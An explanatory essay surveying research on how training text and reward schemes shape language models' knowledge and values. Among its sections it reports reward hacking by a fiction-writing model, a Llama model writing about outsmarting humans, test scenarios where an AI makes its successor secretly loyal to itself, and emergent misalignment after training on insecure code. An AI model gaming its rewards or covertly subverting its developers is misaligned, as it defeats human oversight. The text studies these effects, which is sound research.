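Nearly all these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Apart from Galactica, the largest have 14 billion weights. For comparison, Gu and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has 514 billion weights, with a range from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. They used their law to calculate this from the rarity of the facts GPT-4 could reproduce.

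Gu and colleagues tested 30 released models and found that larger ones generally knew facts about less popular topics, as their theory predicts. Size may help less with subjects that developers have removed from the training text. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered text widened as the models grew. Marosi and Antal confirmed that a skill missing from the training text falls further behind as a model improves at everything else, although the model also needs less text to catch up once examples of the skill are restored.

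Developers who use small models to choose a mixture can also draw the wrong conclusion. A model with 400 million weights might learn nothing from a modest philosophy collection, because every fact in it falls below the threshold. A developer could then reasonably leave the collection out when training a model a thousand times larger, which could have learned the material.

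## Experiments with systems that learn from rewards or from their own practice

A system that learns from rewards keeps whatever behavior raises its score, so how developers score it matters more than what text they train it on. The systems below range from programs that have never processed human writing to language models with some extra training on mathematics. Most of the experiments measure ability, but the ones on curiosity also provide some evidence about interest.

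### What AlphaZero learned

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, started with the rules of chess, shogi and Go and at first played at random. For each position, its neural network estimates who will win and which moves are most promising, and a search then follows those moves several turns ahead. After AlphaZero plays a game against itself, training adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search selected and the result of the game. As the network improves, so does the search, which produces better games for further training.

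*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls it surprising that one design, AlphaZero, could learn chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the chess version examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it beat, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won with a search nearly 900 times slower because it had learned to choose which moves to examine so well.

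In one of its published wins over Stockfish, AlphaZero offered a pawn on the seventh move to bring a knight into the attack. Chess players call this the Polugaevsky gambit, after the Soviet grandmaster who made it famous. AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, so it must have found the idea by itself. Self-play can rediscover a piece of human culture if solving the problem leads to it, but AlphaZero had no way of learning that Polugaevsky had existed.

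AlphaZero learned no physics, programming or poetry, because its only input is a position on a board and it can't take in text on any subject. So it also doesn't fit the guess that a self-taught machine would keep only technical knowledge. Its successors had even less help from people and, according to Communications of the ACM, eventually learned without being given the rules.

### A language model that sets its own problems

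Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to carry self-play over to language models. Their model sets itself programming puzzles, solves them and learns from both activities, in a loop with four steps:

1. The model writes a short program and an input for it. Suppose the program adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list, and the input is [1, 2, 3, 4].
2. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output, which here is 20. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.
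3. The same model tries to solve a puzzle made from these parts. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives 20 (for which [4, 2] would also do), or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs.
4. The interpreter checks the answer, and training rewards the model for its solving and its setting.

The model receives a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle correctly. It is also rewarded for setting puzzles, and this reward depends on how often it can solve them itself. The model attempts each of its puzzles several times, and if a fraction s of the attempts succeed, the reward for setting the puzzle is 1 − s, except that it is 0 when all the attempts succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved twice earns 0.75 and one solved six times earns 0.25. The highest rewards therefore go to puzzles that are hard for the model but not impossible.

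Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The training raised the average score of a model with 7 billion weights, already specialised in code, from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. It also raised the model's average on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the loop contained no human-written mathematics problems. The model's overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on problems that people had collected.

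The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage. The loop requires a pretrained language model, which has already learned Python, English and much else from human text. A model with random weights would write random characters, which would almost never run as code, so it would receive almost no reward. Larger starting models also gained more. Among models specialised in code, the overall gain was 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

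Traces of human culture keep appearing in what the model writes during self-play. One puzzle it set itself used Heron's formula for the area of a triangle, named after an engineer from Roman Egypt. A version that Zhao and colleagues built on Meta's Llama model wrote in the middle of its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". No programming puzzle rewards a sentence like that, so the words must come from what Llama had learned earlier, presumably including some science fiction, though it isn't clear why they appeared there.

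Learning to set good puzzles made only a small difference. When the researchers trained only the solver, the overall average fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. They tested the models only on code and mathematics, so the results don't show whether a model loses knowledge of philosophy while it practises programming.

### Learning from experience instead of from people

AlphaZero's lead researcher, David Silver, thinks AI should learn much more from its own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people can produce competence across many subjects but probably not superhuman ability. They think models have nearly exhausted what they can learn about mathematics, code and science from human data, which doesn't contain new theorems anyway.

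"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes that AI systems learn mainly by acting over long periods and observing the results. Rewards would come from measured consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate for a fitness adviser or exam results for a Spanish tutor, rather than from an expert's opinion of the advice. The paper cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

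Silver and Sutton expect people's writing to play a smaller role, with a little human data guiding a lot of independent learning. They also observe that experience can include people. A dog, for example, learns everything from experience, and much of that experience is of humans. Their list of possible rewards includes sales, "likes" and people's reports of pleasure or pain. An agent rewarded for sales of novels would have to learn a good deal about readers, and probably about novels.

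The proposal suits physics better than ethics. Silver and Sutton say that a machine trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and that only contact with the world could correct such errors. An experiment can refute a theory of falling bodies, but it is much harder to name a measurement that would settle whether Kant was right about lying. An agent that kept only what its measurements confirmed could become an expert on the effects of lies and still have no reason to keep the moral arguments about lying.

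They also explain that agents like AlphaZero were limited to games because a game is a closed problem with one precisely defined reward, while most of life is open-ended and its rewards are vague. Language models got around this difficulty by learning from people's writing, which contains examples of almost every kind of task.

Both men have since founded companies on these ideas. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that it is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital, one of its main investors, writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company works with "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system", and that its learner could rediscover and surpass language, science,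 mathematics and technology.

That list includes language but leaves out philosophy and the arts. If rediscovery works as it did in chess, such a system should find whatever its problems require. Agents that have to coordinate might invent signals, and eventually something like a language. A system that experimented with vibrating strings might discover that a frequency ratio of 3/2 is special. But the agents wouldn't invent English or write *Hamlet*, and discovering the ratio wouldn't inevitably lead a system to the *Well-Tempered Clavier*.

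Sutton's company, Oak Lab, has a similar aim. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* says that he and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, want agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us". They call training on machine-written data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also thinks current deep learning methods are too weak for the job and need fundamentally new ideas. These are statements of intent, several of them from investors, and testing them would require a system with general abilities that learned only from experience.

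### What rewards for mathematics do to other abilities

Language models with extra reward training are much easier to test. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen3-14B, a base model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics problems alone. They trained one version by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. They trained two others by imitation, to predict correct solutions that a larger model had written. One of these learned from solutions with long written reasoning, and the other from solutions without it.

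These are the scores, in per cent. The mathematics column is an average of four tests, and the others are tests that need little step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Mathematics | Questions about a passage | Common sense about time | Following instructions | Recognising false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 10.0 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 35.7 |
| Trained on rewards | 53.8 | 28.2 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 40.7 |
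| Imitation, with reasoning | 49.8 | 1.7 | 38.2 | 42.3 | 2.3 |
| Imitation, without reasoning | 32.3 | 5.3 | 66.1 | 41.4 | 3.3 |

Averaged over the last four columns, rewarding correct answers in mathematics raised the score from 45.7% to 53.2%, while training on worked solutions cut it to 21.1% or 29.0%. So on these tests rewards gave better results than imitation, although people might expect a model rewarded only for right answers to become narrower.

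None of the tests is an exam in philosophy, literature or history. The closest are the questions about passages, some from children's stories and novels, and a Spanish health-service exam that includes psychology. The reward-trained model scored 40.2% on that exam, compared with 37.6% for the base model and about 35% for the imitation models.

Some of the apparent loss or gain of knowledge may be a change in how the model writes its answers. Recognising a false claim is usually a yes-or-no task, so a score of 2.3% is far worse than guessing. Many of the answers were probably in a form that the marking program couldn't read. The base model's 10% on passages seems to have the same cause.

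Huan and colleagues explain the contrast by how much each method changes a model. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own answers more likely, while imitation pushes every word towards another model's way of writing. In their comparison, reward training mainly affected logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the mathematics. The reward-trained model's word probabilities stayed closer to the base model's on every kind of task.

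A second measure, how much the model's internal activity had moved, supports the explanation less well. On the tests that need little reasoning, the movement was nearly equal, at 36.9 for the reward-trained model and 38.2 for the model that had imitated long reasoning. Yet one model's average score was 53.2% and the other's was 21.1%.

Later experiments agree with the main finding. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for mathematics preserved its performance on six tests outside mathematics, while training it by imitation lowered that performance. Transfer also depends on which technical subject is rewarded. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for code did best on code but showed much less benefit in mathematics and science than one rewarded only for mathematics. Since training on code transferred poorly even to science, there is little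 reason to expect it to help with philosophy.

Longer training may cause a model to lose knowledge. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), researchers first trained models on mathematics and then rewarded them only for code. For some models, 0.5% to 5% of the mathematics stage consisted of predicting ordinary training text. After 4,000 updates on code, all of these models scored higher on a science exam and on MMLU, which includes philosophy and history, than a model whose mathematics stage had no such text. A developer might therefore need to add very little ordinary text to help a programming model retain its knowledge of the humanities.

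Reward training can also leave a model's skill with everyday language no better or slightly worse. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) compared ordinary released models with versions that their developers had trained to reason. The reasoning versions were far better at formal problems, but on a test of correcting typing errors, the score was lower in the reasoning version for one pair (48.4%, down from 50.2%) and for another (49.8%, down from 52.9%). These losses are small, and the rewards may not have caused them, since released models can differ in other ways.

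### A release that wrote worse

OpenAI seems to have encountered the same trade-off in a commercial product. At a meeting with developers in late January 2026, a questioner told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users found GPT-5.2's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* and Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) both quote his reply, "I think we just screwed that up." He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and promised that later versions would write better.

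So the report is accurate, but Altman described a decision about where people put their effort. He didn't say that rewards for code had damaged the model's prose, which may have got worse only because it received less attention. He also still thought the decision had been made "for good reason", which suggests that writing may lose out again whenever a company has to choose what to work on.

### Why a short story is hard to reward

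Companies have a commercial reason to improve their models' writing, because many requests to language models have no single right answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open-ended requests, such as those for advice, explanations and creative writing, make up 56.4% of use. The researchers say the gap between models' performance on these requests and on checkable problems has widened as reward training has grown.

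One way to reward this work is to have a judge, usually another language model, score it against a list of criteria called a rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model used a reference answer to help write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The reward can then be the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets.

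Here is an invented rubric for an essay on whether Kant was right that one may not lie even to a murderer:

| Criterion | Weight | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States Kant's position correctly | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains his reason for it | 3 | Yes | No |
| Gives a serious objection | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses an example | 1 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 12/12 = 1.00 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

Essay A could earn full marks with four flat sentences paraphrased from an encyclopedia, while Essay B would earn only two thirds even if it contained an objection that no philosopher had thought of. A better rubric could reward originality, but the judge would have to recognise it. *Autorubric* (2026) observes that rubric-based rewards are easy to interpret but, unlike a program's checks, can't be verified with certainty.

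Vagueness is only part of the difficulty. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, points out that a long question allows many reasonable ideas of quality, so a few fixed criteria will leave some of them out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that a piece of writing may have to satisfy several requirements at once, which a right-or-wrong mark can't separate. Repetition also makes a story worse if others have already used the same twist, while a proof stays correct however many students copy it.

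Training also teaches a model to produce whatever its judge overrates. Motwani and colleagues trained a small model to write fiction, rewarding it according to a fixed rubric. Its reward climbed steadily towards the maximum, but when a stronger judge compared its stories with the original model's, its win rate hardly improved. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing better work.

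Their remedy rests on the idea that a good story is easier to recognise than to write. The model writes several stories for the same prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs. A story's reward is the share of the others that it beats. The judge starts with one criterion and gets another every 100 training steps. The newest criterion always counts for half of the reward, and the older ones divide the rest equally. By the time the model has found a trick that satisfies one criterion, the reward has changed.

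The method kept working for more than 1,000 steps, while earlier methods had stalled within a few hundred. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's in 70.5% of comparisons. On one fiction test, the trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the model trained with the fixed rubric, and its writing stayed more varied. The method also improved answers to health questions.

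These results count against a claim by Sutton. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports his view that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own output, and so can't make real discoveries. The model in this experiment could evaluate its own stories well enough to improve on them, but it learned its standards from human writing. AlphaZero could learn chess without human examples because the rules determine who has won. Fiction has no such rule, and a system that had learned only from its own practice would have no frozen copy able to judge its stories.

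### Agents paid for surprise

Rewards don't have to come from a task at all. Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in video games and simulated worlds on surprise alone. The agent predicts what it will see after each action, and its reward is the size of its error:

r = ‖actual next observation − predicted next observation‖²

In practice, the agent compares simplified descriptions of the two images rather than every pixel. As it learns to predict what it will see in a place, it stops getting rewards there and moves on.

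Rewarding curiosity alone produced behaviour that looks purposeful. An agent playing *Super Mario Bros.* got past 11 levels without any reward for doing so. Dying sends Mario back to the start, where the agent can already predict what it will see, so the curiosity reward favours staying alive. When two curious agents played the tennis game Pong against each other, they learned to keep long rallies going instead of ending them to win points.

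A well-known weakness of the method is that it can reward agents for watching random events. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave agents an action that changed the channel at random. Since the agents could never predict the next picture, they kept earning rewards for as long as they kept changing channels. The television drastically slowed their progress towards the goal of the maze, although some learned to reach it reliably if the experiment ran for long enough.

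Researchers had known of the problem since 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), and one early solution was to reward a fall in error instead of the error itself. Like Schmidhuber's compression reward, this method gives no reward for noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls reliable exploration around such distractions an open problem and proposes a new way to measure learning progress.

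Absolute Zero applies a reward of this kind to a language model, which receives it for setting puzzles of the right difficulty, whether or not anyone wants them solved. Zhao and colleagues describe the ideal as a reward for expected improvement, but their formula rewards difficulty, and a puzzle can be difficult without helping the model improve. Suppose a program scrambles a number through thousands of steps and prints the last digit. A model that can only guess the digit will be right about one time in ten, so the puzzle receives a reward of 0.9, though there is practically nothing to learn from it. The ban on programs with varying outputs excludes true randomness, but it would allow this program, which prints the same digit every time it runs on the same number.

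Researchers can also reward a language model for a style of thinking. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) rewarded models for associative thinking and then tested them on storytelling, code and charts. Scores rose by 8% to 13%, most in storytelling and least in code, where one model got worse. This is some evidence that people can favour the arts by rewarding a style of thinking, just as they favour mathematics by rewarding correct answers.

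### What such an agent would find in a library

If these systems were given a large public library, with pages as their observations and the choice of the next page as their action, AlphaZero would learn nothing from it because it cannot take a page as input.

An agent rewarded for surprise would prefer random digits to a novel. In 1955 the RAND Corporation published *A Million Random Digits with 100,000 Normal Deviates*, a book of numbers for statisticians. Each random digit carries about 3.3 bits of surprise, even for a perfect predictor, while a letter of English might carry only one bit for a good predictor. The agent would therefore get more than three times as much reward per character from the digits as from *Middlemarch*.

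Unlike a television, a book doesn't change, so an agent that could memorise the digits would get no reward from reading them a second time. But it may not be able to memorise a whole library. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a reward for novelty that would not keep an agent watching a television that showed the same few pictures at random, but could keep it watching forever if the pictures were always new. An agent with that reward might read without stopping, and get as much reward from old telephone directories as from poetry.

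An agent rewarded for learning progress would ignore the random digits. If it started without any language, its first gains would come from letter frequencies and the spelling of common words, which it could learn from almost any book. After that, it would learn much as a pretrained language model does, except that it would choose its own data mixture. The models that Wang and colleagues studied improved on books early in training and on code later. An agent that learned in the same order might start with novels and move on to programming manuals. It would leave any subject once its predictions stopped improving, even if there was still much to think about.

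The model from *Absolute Zero* can already read, but its training loop rewards only answers that an interpreter can check. It would do best with chess problems and logic puzzles, and it would need a judge like the one Motwani and colleagues used before it could get any reward from an essay by Montaigne. An agent of the kind Silver and Sutton propose might work at a library's front desk and be rewarded when readers left satisfied. That reward would encourage it to know *Middlemarch* well for as long as people kept asking for the book.

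## Experiments on how training data shapes values

Researchers test whether training text can affect a model's values as well as its knowledge by changing the text and recording what the model then chooses or recommends. The experiments below cover text predictors and the assistants developers make from them. None involves a system that learned by self-play or isolates the effect of verifiable rewards.

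### Text about good and bad AI

Much of the web's writing about AI depicts machines that lie, escape or kill. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could come to behave like them, as Musk fears, by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights.

The baseline model learned from about 550 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text. For the second model, the researchers removed documents about AI and about menacing non-human minds, which made up about 9% of the main collection, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. For the third and fourth, they kept everything and added machine-written documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, equal to about 1% of the training text. In the third model's added documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation does something harmful, while in the fourth's it does the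 right thing and the text explains why it rejected the alternative.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one harmful and one acceptable action. In one of them, an AI has to design its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers had written documents to match the 2,671 questions that came from articles and interviews, but none for the 1,503 that came from textbooks. These are the rates at which the models chose the harmful action before any post-training:

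| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so training on documents about harmful AI mostly removed the baseline model's slight tendency to behave well. Documents about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect. This effect also appeared on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers.

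Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on almost no text about AI in high-stakes situations doesn't learn the considerations involved, while the added documents often describe an AI weighing a harmful action and deciding against it.

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the model trained on the documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on the documents about harmful AI also did better than the baseline, possibly because post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model has already learned to represent clearly.

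The added documents also worked when they were introduced later. In another version, the researchers trained a finished base model on a billion more tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, this model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had received about ten times as many tokens from such documents throughout its training.

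The documents about AI behaving responsibly lowered the model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a multiple-choice personality test. They hardly changed its scores for the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to describe personality, including openness, which covers curiosity and an interest in art.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their models chose between two written actions, which is much simpler than a long task in which an AI could do harm. The models are small and learned mainly from English, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run for each version. They left reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which leading companies now use heavily, out of post-training. The added documents also reduced average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

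### A value that wore off

Some values that a model learns from documents disappear with further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied compassion for animals, partly because developers give it so little attention that other training was unlikely to confuse the results. They trained a released Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 3,000 machine-written documents, such as institutional reports and policy papers. In these documents, organisations that considered animal welfare got better results, but none of the documents contained an instruction to care about animals.

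The model trained on documents scored 77% on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. Training on the documents also increased compassion for people, even though the documents did not discuss people.

The comparison is biased towards the documents, though. They provided 5.12 million tokens about compassion, while the answers provided only 0.19 million. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also both wrote the documents and graded the test, so it may have given higher scores to responses that discussed welfare the way it does.

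Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 5,000 examples, the documents no longer gave an advantage. Tice and colleagues' models kept their advantage through a much longer post-training, perhaps because they had learned from about a thousand times as much text on the desired behaviour. A few thousand pages of moral philosophy might likewise change a model's recommendations only until further training undid the effect.

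### Models that learned only from old texts

Researchers can also train a model only on text written before a certain date. The largest such model in April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels.

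Its moral outlook is old-fashioned too. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared it with GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model, on 12 moral questions adapted from long-running opinion surveys, including questions about married women's jobs, contraception, the death penalty and euthanasia. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence, had the models complete it with a verdict and a reason, and repeated this 25 times.

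The two models gave opposing answers to ten of the twelve questions. For example, given a sentence about spanking a child who misbehaves, talkie completed it with "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse." It called interracial marriage "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage."

This is the clearest example of historical text going with historical values, but ten out of twelve doesn't indicate how often the models would disagree about morality in general, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested questions, partly by looking for subjects on which public opinion had changed. The verdicts from talkie also may not represent public opinion in 1930. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, and talkie's verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Those polls began in the mid-1930s, after talkie's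 texts end, and the people who wrote books and newspapers were not a random sample of the population.

GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in its design and post-training, so the age of the texts may not explain every disagreement. Levine and colleagues have built a better comparison, a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing as talkie but trained on recent web pages. They compared the two models on knowledge, language and arithmetic. Giving both base models the twelve unfinished sentences would show much more directly how much of the difference comes from the texts.

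It is difficult to keep modern influences out of a model trained on old texts. Despite the filtering, talkie still picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues trained it to converse using etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but they also used Anthropic's Claude to judge its replies. After that stage, an earlier version answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

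Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took a stricter approach. They trained their model, TypewriterLM, to answer using only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Even so, another language model wrote many of the questions.

The pattern also appears in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish texts from before 1918 that reproduce the period's prejudices along with its language, although the evidence is a few samples. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a model of classical Chinese repeats its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

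### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Training on technical text can also change a model's values. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that an assistant with safety training could give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after further training on insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) mentions "I am bored" as one of the messages that could draw out such answers. Later researchers got similar results by training on risky financial advice and bad advice on car maintenance.

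The leading explanation is that the model learns a character as well as a skill. Suppose the training data contains thousands of replies like one in which a user asks for a login page and the assistant supplies one with a security flaw, without saying so. A model can predict these replies by learning which flaws to include, or by adopting the character of an assistant who doesn't mind harming users. Its pretraining text contains many people like that, and they do harm in other situations too. Adopting such a character would therefore also change the model's answers about money, marriage and boredom.

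Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which the broad solution was easier for a model to learn and more stable. This may explain why training doesn't find the narrower solution, even when the examples contain only code. Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule for risky financial advice to see whether a model could learn the advice equally well while becoming less harmful elsewhere, but no schedule made much difference.

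Another possibility is that further training erodes the assistant's earlier safety training, so that it behaves more like a base model. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. In two larger sets of questions, the retrained assistant tended to give harmful answers to the same questions as the base model, but the correlation averaged only about 0.3. The two models' overall scores usually differed, so the assistant hadn't just reverted to a base model.

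Some changes also occur without any malice in the training data. Zhang and colleagues collected answers to chemistry questions from a public website and trained models on either the most or the least popular. The unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but the popular ones caused some too. It is hard to see what bad character a model would infer from popular chemistry answers, so loss of earlier training seems a better explanation for that part of the effect.

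*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares the effects of training on insecure and secure code in four families of models. The models answered questionnaires several times while playing different characters. Training on secure code alone made a character's answers 60% less consistent on average. Most of the answers that changed moved by only one point on the rating scale, whereas insecure code often moved them by two or more. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's ratings differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with 2 after secure code and none before either type of training.

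Another result doesn't fit well with the explanation by character. If that explanation is right, training an assistant to supply insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a security class, should change its other answers less, because it isn't deceiving anyone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) includes an "educational" version of the training. At the same stage of training, that version gave harmful answers an average of 6.0% of the time over three runs, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary insecure-code version. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so the difference could be due to chance, but the educational version clearly didn't do better.

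Most answers stayed harmless, but the untouched model gave no harmful answers, and the training examples contained only programming. A developer therefore can't assume that training a model on new technical data will leave its values unchanged. The effect also depends on what the model learned earlier, since a system that had never learned from human writing would have no human characters to draw on.

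Careful pretraining doesn't seem to prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI didn't protect a model against it.

### Whose values a model reflects

Researchers often study a released model's values by asking it questions that pollsters ask people. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found that the answers matched some social groups much better than others. Atari and colleagues compared GPT with people in many countries and found the closest match in the United States and culturally similar places.

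Most of the later studies use the World Values Survey, which has asked people about family, religion, politics and morality since 1981. Its latest wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered 66 countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses the survey because it allows comparisons by country, language and period.

These studies measure both the range of values a model can express when told whose view to give and the much narrower set it expresses by default. A model that can explain how a devout farmer in Morocco and an atheist in Prague would each judge a divorce may still give both of them the same advice about their own marriages.

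There is good evidence that models represent a wide range of values. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how far apart three models place different countries internally, and compared those distances with differences in survey answers across 903 pairs of countries. The correlations were 0.28, 0.34 and 0.52. Geographical distance alone correlates at 0.25 with the survey differences, so one model captures far more about differences in values than geography does, and the other two only somewhat more.

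A modern model can even match the style of a past period more closely than talkie. In tests of writing in the style of a given period, *Chronologic* (2026) reports an average error of 6.6 years for Kimi K3, a modern Chinese model, and 12.6 years for the conversational version of talkie. But talkie scored higher for resembling authentic human writing, and a model can imitate the texts of a period without reproducing the minds of the people who wrote them.

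*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that models simulate some countries' values better than others', and that the main inequalities also appear in a second international survey. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested six models on how attitudes had changed between survey waves. The models often matched a country's views at one time, but their answers for different years were too similar. The problem was worst for political and economic subjects and for many non-Western populations, and naming the year in the question did not reliably help.

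A model can also match a country's typical answer while losing the disagreement within the country. If 60% of a population thinks that adult children should live near their parents, a model that gives that answer every time matches the majority but leaves out the other 40%. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) describes this kind of trade-off between fitting a culture better and keeping the diversity of its answers.

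By default, GPT-5.5 expresses a narrower range of moral views than talkie. When Yakura and colleagues collected 300 verdicts from GPT-5.5, 94 commented on the question instead of taking a position, so the researchers had to make the model choose a side. Most of its verdicts on any given question were then the same word, whereas talkie's were divided on euthanasia and spanking. Post-training has probably taught GPT-5.5 to present fewer moral views as its own, but this doesn't mean it has learned fewer than talkie.

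The default also varies between users. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared the political positions that a model treats as neutral in 16 languages and on 14 topics. The neutral position changed with the language of the question, but no language leaned the same way on every topic. Two languages could be far apart on one topic and close together, or reversed, on another. A person who asks for advice in Chinese may therefore get different political assumptions from someone who asks in English, even if neither mentions politics.

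Advice on personal problems probably reveals an AI's default values better than a questionnaire. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) uses dilemmas that end with "What should I do?" and compares the advice with survey scores for ten countries, on a scale from 1 (most collectivist) to 5 (most individualist). Nigeria scores 1.94, the United States 3.52 and Japan 4.07. An assistant that always gave advice at the American level would be 1.58 points too individualist for Nigerians and, contrary to the stereotype, 0.55 points too collectivist for the Japanese.

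### Writing a character for a model

Developers now write down the defaults they want their models to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and lists several Claude models among the contributors. The document is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the published instructions that Claude Opus 4.5 receives at the start of a conversation (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

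In the document, as quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic says it wants Claude to explore its own existence "with curiosity and openness", without assuming that it is either a science-fiction robot or a digital human. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, the company says it doesn't know whether Claude has experiences, but that if Claude feels something like "curiosity when exploring ideas", this matters to Anthropic. Claude's developers have therefore given it a reason to discuss the philosophy of mind, so its behaviour when left without a task can't be attributed to intelligence or general reading alone.

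Before the document was officially released, a model showed signs of having been trained on it. Willison reports that late in 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values, and that Askell confirmed the description had been used in training. This is strong evidence that the model had learned the text, but a model can recite a rule without following it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

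To measure the document's effect on curiosity, researchers would need to train two versions of Claude in the same way, except for leaving the passages on curiosity out of one version's training. They could then compare how often each version asks questions or pursues an idea beyond what the user needs.

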